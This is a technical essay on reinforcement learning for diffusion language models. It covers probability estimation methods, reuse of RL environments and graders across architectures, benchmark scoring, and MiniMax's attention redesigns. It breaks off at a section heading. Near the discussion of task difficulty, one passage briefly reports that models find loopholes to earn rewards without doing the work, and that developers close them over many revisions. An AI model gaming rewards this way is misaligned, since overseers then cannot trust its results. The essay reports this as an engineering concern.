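Most research on RL for diffusion language models uses masked diffusion, in which noise replaces tokens with a blank mask. LLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, is the usual test case. Training picks a random t between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability t, and minimizes

loss = −(1/t) · Σ over masked tokens of log p(original token | partly masked text).

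Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only a small change. Training masks tokens in the answer but not in the prompt, so developers can reuse ordinary prompts and answers.

To generate an answer, the model starts with every position masked and fills in some tokens on each pass, usually those it predicts most confidently. It can fill in the same answer in many orders, and the order affects the answer's probability. Suppose a model has to fill two blanks with "New York". It might give "New" a probability of 0.5 and then "York" 0.6, which multiply to 0.30. Or it might fill the second blank first, with 0.4 for "York" and then 0.9 for "New", which multiply to 0.36. If it is equally likely to start with either blank, the answer's true probability is the average, 0.33.

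Two blanks can be filled in two orders, but 256 blanks can be filled in about 10⁵⁰⁷. An exact probability would have to include all of them, so Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it intractable in *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*. Developers therefore have to estimate π(A) in the DPO formula and the ratio ρ in GRPO.

### Three ways to estimate it

Diffu-GRPO, from April 2025, uses the least compute to estimate an answer's log probability. It masks the entire answer, has the model predict all the tokens in one pass, and sums their log probabilities. It also masks random parts of the prompt to vary the estimates. But when the model generates an answer, it fills in the last words with nearly all the others visible, so the single-pass estimate is too low for tokens that are easy to predict from their neighbors.

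Two months later, Coupled-GRPO masked two copies of each answer so that every token was hidden in exactly one of them. Averaging over the two copies reduces the noise. The model now predicts each token with part of the answer visible, as it does when generating text. But the masks are still random, whereas real generation reveals tokens in an order that depends on the model's confidence.

Other methods estimate the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that never exceeds the true log probability:

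B(answer) = average over t and random masks of (1/t) · Σ over masked tokens of log p(token | partly masked answer).

B is the training objective with its sign reversed, so the code to compute it already exists. GRPO can then replace its ratio with ρ ≈ exp(B_new − B_old). But each estimate of B can use only a few random masks, so it is noisy, and the exponential amplifies the noise. An error of 0.2 in the difference changes ρ by 22 percent, about as much as the clipping rule usually allows in a whole round of training. More masks reduce the noise, but each one takes another pass through the network.

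A lower bound is also less useful for bad answers. Raising the bound guarantees a minimum probability for a good answer, but lowering it doesn't guarantee that a bad answer has become less likely. SPG, a method from Ma and colleagues, therefore uses an upper bound for incorrect answers.

DPO has the same problem. LLaDA 1.5 applies preference tuning to a diffusion model by using the evidence lower bound in place of the probabilities. It uses the same random masks for the model and its frozen copy, so much of the noise cancels when the two are compared. In results collected by Ma and colleagues, this raised LLaDA's score on grade-school mathematics from 78.2 to 83.3, but its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, stayed about the same.

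### What faster estimates gained

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the noise and the computation. Before generating an answer, their method copies 5 percent of its tokens from an answer the model wrote earlier, which leaves fewer tokens to estimate. It never copies the final result, because the model could then be rewarded without solving the problem. The method also skips the last 5 percent of the passes and fills in the remaining blanks all at once. The table compares it with two other ways of running GRPO on LLaDA.

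| Task | Before RL | Diffu-GRPO | GRPO with lower bound | Liu and colleagues | Training time compared with Diffu-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 32.8 | 32.8 | 34.2 | 36.2 | 13.1 percent less |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 77.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 1.4 percent less |
| Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) | 16.8 | 25.4 | 36.3 | 66.0 | 3.4 percent less |

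Liu and colleagues emphasize a 13.1 percent cut in training time on one task, MATH, and a relative accuracy gain of up to 81.7 percent on another, Countdown, where the score rose from 36.3 to 66.0. On the two mathematics tests, accuracy rose by 2 points or less over the stronger alternative. Other methods in Ma and colleagues' collection score higher on Countdown, up to 87.5, although the set-ups differ.

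All these methods still base their estimates on contexts that differ from those in real generation. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this mismatch as the central problem. Replaying every step of a generation and scoring the tokens in the context the model had at that step would remove the mismatch. But a typical answer takes about 256 steps, so training would need that many passes per answer instead of one.

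He and colleagues replay 16 steps, chosen mostly from those where the model was least certain. The model was already at least 90 percent certain of more than 80 percent of tokens when it filled them in, so most steps carry little information about which choices mattered. Replaying 16 steps takes about as much compute as generating the answer did.

A smaller mismatch remains. At each replayed step, the method scores how well the model predicts the finished answer, including words it would normally fill in much later, with more context. The model gives some of these words a probability close to zero. When He and colleagues kept every token, the average gradient size was 3,232, compared with 8 when they dropped tokens with a probability below 0.2. After this filtering, the training signal comes from only about 13 percent of each answer's tokens.

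The method improved LLaDA's score on MATH-500 from 36.4 to 43.8 with 256 generation steps. It improved Dream, a diffusion model converted from the transformer Qwen2.5-7B, from 38.0 to 48.6. Dream needed only about 100 training steps, and He and colleagues suspect that RL recovered reasoning skills that the conversion had suppressed. If they are right, a converted model keeps more of the original model's ability than its scores suggest. But Dream was also less stable than LLaDA and needed a stronger penalty against drifting from its starting point, so developers have to re-tune RL to bring out that ability.

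### A setting that transformers do not have

Many diffusion models, such as DiffusionGemma, write block by block, so their developers have to choose a block size, a setting that token-by-token models don't have. *Block-R1* (Jiang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) found that the best size for RL depends on the subject. Mathematics can benefit from small blocks, which let the model check each step before continuing. A Sudoku puzzle may suit larger blocks, because its rows and columns all have to fit together.

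Jiang and colleagues trained the diffusion model LLaDA on six subjects together with one block size. It did worse than models trained on each subject separately, and sometimes worse than it had before any RL. NVIDIA's token-by-token hybrid, by contrast, did best when trained on everything together. To address LLaDA's poor results, Jiang and colleagues built a dataset of 41,000 problems, each labeled with a suitable block size. They chose each label by running a stronger and a weaker diffusion model on the problem at several block sizes and picking the size at which the stronger model's lead was largest. A developer could reuse the problems from an ordinary RL dataset but would have to add these labels.

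### How well diffusion models reason now

Ma and colleagues list 30 RL methods for diffusion language models from April 2025 to August 2026, 27 of them tested on LLaDA. The scores below come from their comparison. A dash means they report no score.

| Model | Type | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, before RL | Diffusion | 36.2 | 49.4 | 11.7 |
| Mask-Aware PG | Diffusion with RL | 52.9 | 44.0 | 96.2 |
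| LFPO | Diffusion with RL | – | 75.6 | – |
| TraDo-8B-Thinking | Diffusion with RL | 87.4 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Token by token | 72.8 | 84.8 | 21.0 |
| o4-mini | Token by token | 98.2 | 97.3 | – |

The best small diffusion model beats Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, but Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and does not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, is far ahead of every diffusion model in the collection on mathematics and code. The diffusion models score higher than Qwen2.5 on Sudoku, but unlike Qwen2.5 they were trained with RL on that kind of puzzle.

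Small differences in this table mean little. Before RL, LLaDA scores 49.4 on HumanEval here, but 35.9 to 39.0 in He and colleagues' tests with different generation lengths. Evaluation settings therefore change the score more than many of the RL methods do.

Researchers also train and test diffusion models on easier problems than they use for the leading token-by-token models. Liu and colleagues and He and colleagues trained on answers of 256 tokens, while NVIDIA allowed 49,000. NVIDIA now tests its hybrids on repairing real software, and none of the diffusion results above come from such tasks. He and colleagues write that diffusion models still trail on many benchmarks and blame immature training methods. They may be right, but a more basic limit could also explain the scores.

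The three best results on MATH-500 come from TraDo, DiRL and StableDRL, which were all tested on SDAR, a model that writes block by block. A block of four tokens can be written in only 24 orders, so its probability is much easier to calculate than that of a 256-token answer. Diffusion models may therefore reason best when they write in small blocks, though this makes them slower, and speed is part of their appeal.

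When a new architecture changes how a model generates text, developers can reuse SFT data and GRPO's way of turning rewards into advantages, but they have to rebuild the estimate of the answer's probability. They have had usable versions since 2025, although they replace them often and don't seem to have settled on one.

### Learning without an imitation stage

A system that never imitated text would have a different problem, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a task once in 100 tries has a 15 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.16 percent. SFT makes RL practical partly by raising the success rate before RL starts.

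Developers of diffusion models already use several methods to train models that rarely succeed at a task. IGPO inserts parts of a correct solution while the model writes, and Jiang and colleagues give partial credit for incomplete answers. A model that learned only from experience could use partial credit but not IGPO's hints, which come from existing solutions. It would have to start with very easy tasks, and its developers would have to tune how quickly the tasks get harder and how much the model experiments.

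GRPO also assumes that the learner can try the same prompt many times. A program can repeat a mathematics problem 16 times, but a system that manages a factory cannot return to the same Monday morning. It would need an estimate V of how much reward to expect from each situation, so that it could tell whether an action turned out better than expected. The older RL method PPO calculates this as

surprise = reward now + γ · V(next situation) − V(current situation).

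The constant γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps in the future counts for only 0.004 percent of its value, but with γ = 0.999 it counts for 37 percent. If γ is too low, the learner could ignore everything beyond the near future. GRPO drops V, so experience with today's language models gives little guidance on setting γ or training V.

Such a system might not need the probability of its own output. AlphaZero trained its network to copy the moves that its own search selected, which requires no probability ratio ρ. That worked because a program can simulate future moves exactly in chess and Go. Published work on post-training studies language models that were pretrained on trillions of tokens, so it provides hardly any evidence about which settings would suit a learner without that pretraining.

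## Do learning environments, automatic graders and benchmarks carry over?

Reinforcement learning requires tasks for the model to attempt and a way to score the attempts. Most existing RL environments and benchmarks would work with a new architecture, because they exchange text with the model and check the result. The exceptions are graders and tests that rely on a model's probabilities or internal values. Developers would also have to choose tasks of suitable difficulty, as they already do for each new model.

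### Inside a coding environment

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in an open-source program. The environment contains the program's repository as it stood before the fix, a description of the problem, tests to run at the end, and a Docker container, which packages the program with the compiler and libraries it needs. *SWE-World* (2026) divides such an environment into layers. The file system holds the code, and a terminal lets the agent search and edit it. These two layers form a sandbox that works for any repository, but the agent also needs the container to run the program and its tests. Containers are the hardest part to produce because every repository has its own installation steps and version conflicts.

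MiniMax makes these environments in bulk from GitHub, where programmers submit changes as pull requests. A good pull request already includes a description, the changed code and tests. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes six stages:

1. Collect accepted pull requests from public repositories with permissive licenses, and keep those with relevant tests.
2. Have an AI agent write a build script for each one, run it, read the errors and revise it until the container works.
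3. Label each pull request by type, such as bug fix, new feature or speed improvement.
4. Construct a reward from tests that suit that type.
5. Have a model check that the description matches the tests, and fill in anything missing.
6. Create variants by adding more bugs, merging neighboring changes into a longer task, or asking the agent to write the test instead of the fix.

MiniMax checks bug fixes with two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the real fix, so they show whether the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch new bugs. MiniMax first runs the original programmer's fix against the tests and keeps the task only if it passes. The collection covers more than ten programming languages.

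During training, the agent receives the task description as text, writes a command, reads the output and continues. In NVIDIA's version, the environment then extracts the agent's changes, runs the tests and returns a pass or a fail. None of this depends on how the model produces its commands, so a transformer, a hybrid and a diffusion model could all train on the same task. MiniMax's training system, Forge, also supports agents it can reach only through an API.

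The software around the environment depends a little more on the model's architecture. NVIDIA's open framework, NeMo Gym, has three kinds of server. The agent server runs the exchange, the resource server computes the reward, and the model server connects to an inference engine such as vLLM. The model server also records the log probability of every token the model generates, which GRPO requires. Developers of a diffusion model would have to change what the model server records, but they could keep the agent and resource servers. Any new architecture would also need an inference engine fast enough to serve hundreds of sandboxes at once.

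### Evidence of reuse

Another developer has trained a quite different model with NVIDIA's resources. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model from Motif Technologies, which has its own tokenizer with 220,160 entries and an unusual attention layer that subtracts one attention pattern from another to cancel out irrelevant text. Motif connected its training software to NVIDIA's RL library and used NeMo Gym for its environments and graders. NVIDIA's Nemotron collections also supplied most of the fine-tuning data and about 70 percent of the pretraining text. NVIDIA had assembled these resources for hybrids with Mamba layers, whereas Motif 3 uses only attention. But both kinds of model write one token at a time, and Motif added many tasks of its own.

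NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 21 environments and 37 RL datasets, and released most of the environments. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) used the RL tasks from the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, 93,244 in all. The researchers first had to restore 22,056 mathematics prompts that the public release left out. They scored every answer with rule-based checkers rather than a model judge. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) fine-tuned several model families on the same 200,000 Nemotron conversations.

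Licenses can be a bigger obstacle to reuse than architecture. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), Qwen and DeepSeek models generated much of one Nemotron dataset, so anyone who distributes a model trained on it has to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek license terms.

Commercial environments can also be reused across models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies buy a replica of a website once, reuse it for later models, and keep the recorded runs to train on. NVIDIA has an RL method that finds the turns in such recordings where its model is unsure what to do, then rewards the model for choosing an action similar to the expert's. This takes far less interaction with live environments. A new model could learn from the same recordings, although Olmo Hybrid's post-training results suggest that developers should check which teachers suit it.

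These examples involve replacing layers. Researchers have mostly trained diffusion language models on short problems, so the case for reusing long agent environments with them is based on how the environments work, not on examples.

### What environments cost and who builds them

Automated pipelines have made coding environments cheap. *daVinci-Env* (2026) estimates that a ten-day run on 64 machines costs $891,000, or $19.66 per environment, which implies about 45,000 environments. GPUs account for 97 percent of the cost. Agents still fail to build working containers for some repositories. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), the best system succeeded on 180 of 200 repositories, and Anthropic's Claude Code on 171.

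Environments for other kinds of work cost much more. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report on interviews with 18 people at AI companies and environment startups. The usual price was $200 to $2,000 per task. A simple replica of a website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five. Coding environments are cheaper partly because GitHub supplies the problem and the tests, while experts usually have to write both for office work.

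Specialized startups, data-labeling companies, AI developers and makers of office software all build learning environments. Halluminate makes environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says its customers include four of the five top closed-model companies in the United States and its annualized revenue is in the mid-eight figures (Shao 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Plato simulates whole workplaces (Stanciuc 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Bespoke Labs' investors include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

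Spending on environments is large but much smaller than spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* makes a similar comparison for a single task. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, one training run spends $480 on the task. Five runs spend $2,400, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in making them look cheap beside compute. If a new architecture needed a tenth of the compute, five runs would cost $240, and the task would often cost more than the training, though a developer who already owned the task would not have to pay for it again.

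### What different graders need

| Grader | What it needs | What happens when the architecture changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, answer checkers, proof checkers | A finished output in the right format | Carries over |
| Model judge | Readable text or a working product | Carries over, but developers should check it for bias |
| Reward model with a scoring layer | Readable text and the older model it is built on | Carries over as it is, but moving it to the new architecture means retraining it |
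| Step-by-step grader | Reasoning written out in order | Carries over only if the new model reasons in text |
| Teacher that scores each token | A shared vocabulary and token probabilities | Rebuild |

Programs that check answers are the easiest to reuse. A proof checker accepts a valid proof no matter what wrote it. NVIDIA added an environment for formal proofs to Nemotron 3 Super's training. Motif checked answers with mathematical software where it could and used a model judge for open-ended proofs.

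For its hybrid models, NVIDIA built a model judge from Qwen3-235B, a transformer. The judge compares two answers, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. To judge 16 answers, NVIDIA arranges them in a circle, compares each with the next, and averages each answer's scores from its two comparisons. This takes 16 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120.

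MiniMax uses an agent as the judge when a task is to build an application from scratch. The agent starts the application and rejects it immediately if it doesn't run. If it runs, the agent clicks through the main features and then rates the design. This method would work for any model that can write code.

Model judges can favor familiar styles, which could be unfair to an unusual model. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared early model judges with human raters. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25 percent higher. Both judges also favored some other models, so the experiment couldn't establish that they preferred their own style. When the researchers padded answers with reworded repetitions, GPT-4 wrongly preferred the padded version 9 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5.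 Today's judges are much stronger, so these figures show that the problem exists but not how large it is now.

Judges can also favor an answer because it comes first or second. Motif's judge compares each document with a reference in both orders, while NVIDIA's circle puts each answer first in one comparison and second in the other. Changing the order doesn't remove a preference for a style. A hybrid trained on ordinary text probably writes much like a transformer, so this preference would have little effect on its scores. A system that developed its own way of writing might get low scores for good answers, or learn to imitate the judge's style. Its developers could check for this by having people rate a sample of its answers and comparing those ratings with the judge's. NVIDIA's newer judge follows written principles, so developers can change some of its preferences by changing the principles.

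Older reward models work differently. Developers take a trained language model and replace its last layer with one that turns the internal values at the end of an answer into a single score s. They then train it on pairs in which people preferred answer A to answer B, minimizing

loss = −log σ( s(A) − s(B) ).

A trained reward model can score text from any source, but the developer has to keep running the older language model it was built on, because the scoring layer works only with that model's internal values. To build a reward model on the new architecture, developers would have to repeat the training, though they could reuse the preference pairs. A grader that reads the internal values of the model being trained would stop working when the architecture changed.

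Step-by-step graders, which mark each line of a model's reasoning, can be expensive to build. OpenAI's 2023 dataset for training one contains 800,000 human labels on individual steps. A hybrid could use such a grader unchanged. A diffusion model's finished reasoning is also readable, but the model may have written step five before step three, so a low score on step three doesn't show which pass went wrong. If a model reasoned in internal values without writing anything, there would be no steps to grade. NVIDIA's judge avoids this problem because it scores only the final answer.

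Teachers that score each token are the most closely tied to the architecture. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the teacher gives token t the score

score_t = log p_teacher(token t | earlier text) − log p_student(token t | earlier text).

The score is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. NVIDIA adopted this method because it trained on so many environments that each kind of task had only a small share of every batch. A score for every token gives the student much more information than one reward per answer. But both models must use the same vocabulary and produce a probability for each token. The developer of a new architecture would therefore have to train new teachers, but could still use the existing environments to do so. Motif trained six of its seven specialist teachers this way, on 13 groups of tasks, and the seventh by imitation.

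### How benchmarks score

Some benchmarks need only a model's answer, so any architecture that can produce one can be evaluated on them. For AIME, a mathematics contest, the evaluator compares the final answer with the correct one. For SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, it runs tests on the changed code. These benchmarks can still miss a weakness, as MiniMax found with an earlier hybrid.

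Many multiple-choice tests instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports both kinds of score. For MMLU-Pro, the model reasons in writing and the evaluator checks whether its answer exactly matches the right one. For ARC-Challenge, a science test, the evaluator usually divides the log probability of each option by the option's length and picks the highest result. If a model gives "iron" a log probability of −6 and "carbon dioxide" −14, "iron" is likelier overall, but the scores per character are −1.5 and −1, so the evaluator records "carbon dioxide" as the model's answer.

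A diffusion model can take some of these tests directly. If the options are labelled A to D, the evaluator can leave one blank for the letter and read the probabilities in a single pass. If the options are longer phrases, the model can only estimate their probabilities. The usual estimate is a lower bound, which may be closer to the true probability for one phrase than for another, so the estimates could rank the options differently than the true probabilities would. Neither version would work for a learner that doesn't assign probabilities to text.

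Such a model could write its answer instead. That works well after post-training, but a base model may not answer in the expected form. For example, Ai2 saw a GSM8K score fall from 49 to 0 when the format changed. The problem would therefore be worst early in development, when teams rely on quick tests of small base models to choose data and settings.

Developers can also use likelihood to test a model without any questions. NVIDIA measured how well Nemotron 3 Nano predicted code at each position in texts of more than a million tokens. The average error kept falling at later positions, which suggests that the model was using the earlier text. To test this in a model that doesn't provide likelihoods, developers would need questions about long documents, such as those in the RULER benchmark.

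### Resetting the difficulty

An environment can run correctly with a new model and still not help train it, because GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures on each task. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to solve a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. At 3 percent, a group of 64 attempts has an 86 percent chance of including at least one success. One interviewee suggested retiring a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. These rates depend on the model as well as the task, so many tasks in an old collection could be too easy or too hard for a new architecture with different strengths.

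Environment makers can reply that measuring difficulty takes little compute and is already routine. NVIDIA chose and ordered Nemotron 3 Nano's tasks by having the model attempt all of them after supervised fine-tuning, and when progress stalled, it measured again with the improved model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* repeated the measurement before RL and added new environments, including one for financial research. Motif had its model try each candidate prompt four to eight times and removed those it never solved or solved too reliably. RL often makes 16 attempts per prompt, so four to eight attempts take at most half as much generation as one RL pass through the same prompts.

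The measurement costs more for long coding tasks. The *daVinci-Env* team spent about $576,000 running another model on each task four times and selecting tasks by difficulty. That sum is about two-thirds of the cost of building the environments, although it also covered a second collection of tasks. A large company could easily afford this, but a small team might not be able to.

Developers can also change a task's difficulty without writing a new task. MiniMax's Terminal-Gym removes hints from a task's instructions and favors versions that a reference model rarely solves. For web research, MiniMax rewrites questions to obscure the names in them. A weaker model could start with the versions that keep the hints.

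A much more capable model would need harder tasks than these methods can produce. Wu told Shao that Halluminate has to roughly double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months to keep them useful. Wu sells environments and so has an interest in saying this, but the claim fits with NVIDIA refreshing its tasks for each model. Existing environments therefore become less useful even if the architecture stays the same. Some are still hard for current models. In August 2026 Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 tasks that simulated reviewing a company before buying it, and the best average score was 51 percent.

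Developers would also have to check other settings, such as time limits. Motif allowed its agents 100 turns and one hour for a terminal task. A model that wrote at a quarter of the speed, as one converted byte model did on Chinese text, might run out of time on tasks it could otherwise solve. A new kind of model might also find new ways to earn rewards without doing the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees said closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision, and developers have mostly closed the ones that current models found.

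### Tests for a model that keeps learning

Today's RL environments restore the same starting point for every attempt, and most benchmarks assume that the model stays the same from one question to the next. If a model learned during use, its score on question 50 could depend on what it learned from the first 49 and on their order. An evaluator could reset the model before each question, but the test would then measure only what the model already knew, not how well it learned.

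Older research on continual learning offers a starting point. In 2017 David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed teaching a system T tasks in sequence and testing it on all of them after each one. If R(i, j) is its score on task j after learning task i, then

backward transfer = average over i < T of [ R(T, i) − R(i, i) ].

Suppose a system scores 80 on the first task and 85 on the second right after learning each, then 70 and 75 after learning a third. Its backward transfer is −10, meaning its scores on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 10 points. The researchers tested this measure on small image-recognition problems, and someone would still have to build an equivalent test for office work or software.

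Halluminate's tasks come close in one respect. In one, an agent had to revise a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and four meeting notes while the terms of the deal kept changing. Agents sometimes relied on information that later messages had replaced. But the whole task takes place within one attempt, so it tests whether a model can keep track of changes, not whether it improves with experience.

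Developers could build longer benchmarks partly from existing parts. For example, an evaluator could give a model the pull requests from a GitHub repository in order and check whether it got better at working on that program. The containers and tests would carry over, but the evaluator would need a new scoring rule. Such a benchmark would also be slow. With enough machines, an evaluator can run a fixed model on 1,000 one-hour tasks at once and finish in an hour. A model that has to learn from each task before starting the next would need about six weeks, and more compute would help only if it made each task shorter.

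## What did MiniMax learn from switching its attention design twice?

Changing the attention layers leaves the rest of a transformer unchanged, yet MiniMax needed three attempts to find a design that used less compute and that it kept. It released a very large hybrid model in January 2025, went back to full attention in October 2025, and adopted sparse attention in June 2026. Its researchers publicly explained each change, including what went wrong and what worked.

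| Release | Model | Attention design | Parameters, with those used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | MiniMax-Text-01 | One full-attention layer after every seven Lightning layers | 456 billion (45.9 billion) |
| June 2025 | M1 | Same as MiniMax-Text-01 | 456 billion (45.9 billion) |
| October 2025 | M2 | Full attention in every layer | 229.9 billion (9.8 billion) |
| June 2026 | M3 | Sparse attention in all but the first three layers | 428 billion (23 billion) |
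| December 2026 | M4 | A second version of sparse attention in all 68 layers | 2.74 trillion (66 billion) |

### The Lightning hybrid

If Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of N tokens, attention first computes QKᵀ, a table with N × N entries, and then multiplies it by V. Linear attention leaves out softmax, a step between the two multiplications that turns the scores into weights. The order of the multiplications can then change:

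(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV).

The product KᵀV is a small table whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. But a language model may use only earlier tokens, so the layer has to update the table one token at a time, which is slow on a GPU. Lightning Attention, which MiniMax's researchers developed, splits the text into blocks. It compares tokens directly inside each block and uses the running table for all earlier blocks.

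*MiniMax-01* (2025) explains that existing software was built mainly for softmax attention, so the company redesigned its training and inference frameworks and wrote its own kernels. The kernels reached over 75 percent of the theoretical speed of NVIDIA's H20 chip. The model could train on texts of a million tokens.

MiniMax then used this model as the base for M1. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the gradients suddenly exploded during further training when the team lengthened the training texts too quickly. The team blamed the Lightning layers, because the early ones concentrate on nearby text and their parameters could not keep up with changes in the later ones. Lengthening the texts in four stages, from 32,000 tokens to a million, eased the problem.

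Reinforcement learning exposed a different fault. The training and generation kernels computed at different precision, and rewards stopped rising until the team corrected the mismatch.

GRPO also worked badly on the hybrid, and MiniMax traced this to its clipping rule. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often begin a correction in a model's reasoning, but the base model gave them low probabilities. If training raises such a word from 1 percent to 3 percent, the ratio ρ is 3. With a limit of 1.2, GRPO then stops learning from that word. MiniMax updated the model 16 times on each batch of answers, so these words dropped out after the first update. Its replacement, CISPO, caps the word's weight and keeps learning from it:

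gradient for a token = min(ρ, limit) · advantage · gradient of log p(token).

The fault was worse in the hybrid but not unique to it. On Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary transformer, CISPO also beat GRPO, and it matched another method in half as many training steps. MiniMax still used CISPO to train M4, so it kept this part of its post-training recipe through both changes of attention.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

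Sun, who led M2's pretraining, calls evaluation the biggest obstacle. While developing the hybrid, MiniMax relied on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench, a test on long documents. The hybrid looked as good as full attention on these benchmarks, and smaller test models gave the same result. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer.

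MiniMax built a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun did not know whether the match would hold for a larger model or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses, because the company had not run those experiments.

In such experiments, a developer needs roughly 2,200 attempts per model to tell a true 3-point difference from chance when each model solves about half the tasks. Harder tasks also take longer, so Sun found it ironic that research meant to save compute needed so much of it.

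The precision fault in M1 was another reason. Sun writes that MiniMax could have spotted it earlier, but the team understood Lightning Attention's numerical behavior only after RL had failed. A company that had checked only pretraining scores would not have known about the fault.

The remaining reason was software. Linear attention was far more sensitive to rounding than full attention, which made it hard to store the running table in low precision. MiniMax also lacked good ways to combine linear attention with prefix caching and speculative decoding. In theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but many linear designs lost much of that gain because they were memory-bound even in training. Sun thought all of these problems were solvable, and by July 2026, nine months later, the open-source engines had working answers to most of them, while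 the concern about evaluation has held up better.

### The sliding-window test

MiniMax also tried a simpler way to save compute on M2, sliding-window attention, in which each token looks back only at a recent stretch of text. The team varied the share of full attention, mixed the two kinds within and between layers, changed the position signals, and added special tokens for the model to attend to. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares the scores of one sliding-window version with those of full attention.

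| Test | What it measures | Full attention | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After pretraining** | | | |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | Finding the commonest words in a long list | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, 128K tokens | The same task on a longer list | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB | Translating with the help of reference text in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
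| **After supervised fine-tuning** | | | |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| XBench-ds | Searching for information | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| τ²-Bench retail | Customer service with tools | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench telecom | Customer service with tools | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 54.7 | 50.2 |

A team that looked only at MMLU and MATH would have seen no difference between the two models. Both also scored 99 on the long-text test at 32,000 tokens. The weakness appeared only when the task required information from a much longer text.

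MiniMax's researchers reported in *No Free Lunch*, a November 2025 post written with LMSYS, that every variant did extremely badly on agent tasks. The scores MiniMax published in May 2026 are more mixed. The sliding-window model lost on five of the seven agent benchmarks but won on the other two. Some of the gaps are also tiny, such as 53.4 against 51.5 on GAIA-103, a difference of two questions out of 103.

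Sun's explanation is that the model had learned early in pretraining which heads should search the whole text, and later training could hardly change them. The experiment therefore tested converting a finished model, and it is weaker evidence about models trained with sliding windows from the start, as Olmo 3 was.

### How M3's sparse attention works

M3 lets each token search the whole text, pick a few promising blocks, and use ordinary attention on those blocks, rather than summarizing old text or ignoring it. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* that they kept softmax attention to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible.

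M3 has 64 query heads but only 4 key-value heads, so 16 query heads share each set of keys and values. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, is common in open models. For each token and each of the four groups, the layer works as follows:

1. A small index query is compared with a small index key for every earlier token.
2. The layer divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and scores each block by its best match.
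3. It selects 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token.
4. The 16 query heads in the group run ordinary attention over the selected blocks, which hold at most 2,048 tokens.

Each block is either selected or skipped, so the ordinary training signal can't teach the index to choose well. Lai and colleagues added a penalty for any mismatch between the index's scores and the weights that the real attention gives to the same tokens. They also stopped this penalty from altering the rest of the network, because letting it do so made training diverge within a few hundred steps in small trials. The model uses full attention for the first 40 billion tokens while the index learns. Without this warmup, a nearly random index would pick useless blocks.

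With N tokens, H_q query heads, H_kv key-value heads, d numbers per head and a budget of 2,048 tokens, the arithmetic per layer is

full attention: 2 · H_q · d · N²

sparse attention: H_kv · d · N² + 4 · H_q · d · N · 2,048.

At about a million tokens, sparse attention needs 28.4 times less arithmetic than full attention. The index accounts for nearly 90 percent of the remaining arithmetic. Because it still compares every token with every earlier one, the saving can never exceed 32 times. By the same formula, sparse attention needs more arithmetic than full attention below roughly 4,200 tokens.

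Lai and colleagues also had to change the order in which the kernel reads memory. Their kernel takes each block in turn and gathers all the queries that chose it. The obvious method, taking each query in turn and loading the blocks it chose, makes the GPU load popular blocks again and again. By their formulas, their kernel does about 85 arithmetic operations for each byte moved to or from main memory, compared with about 16 for the obvious method.

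### The test on 109 billion parameters

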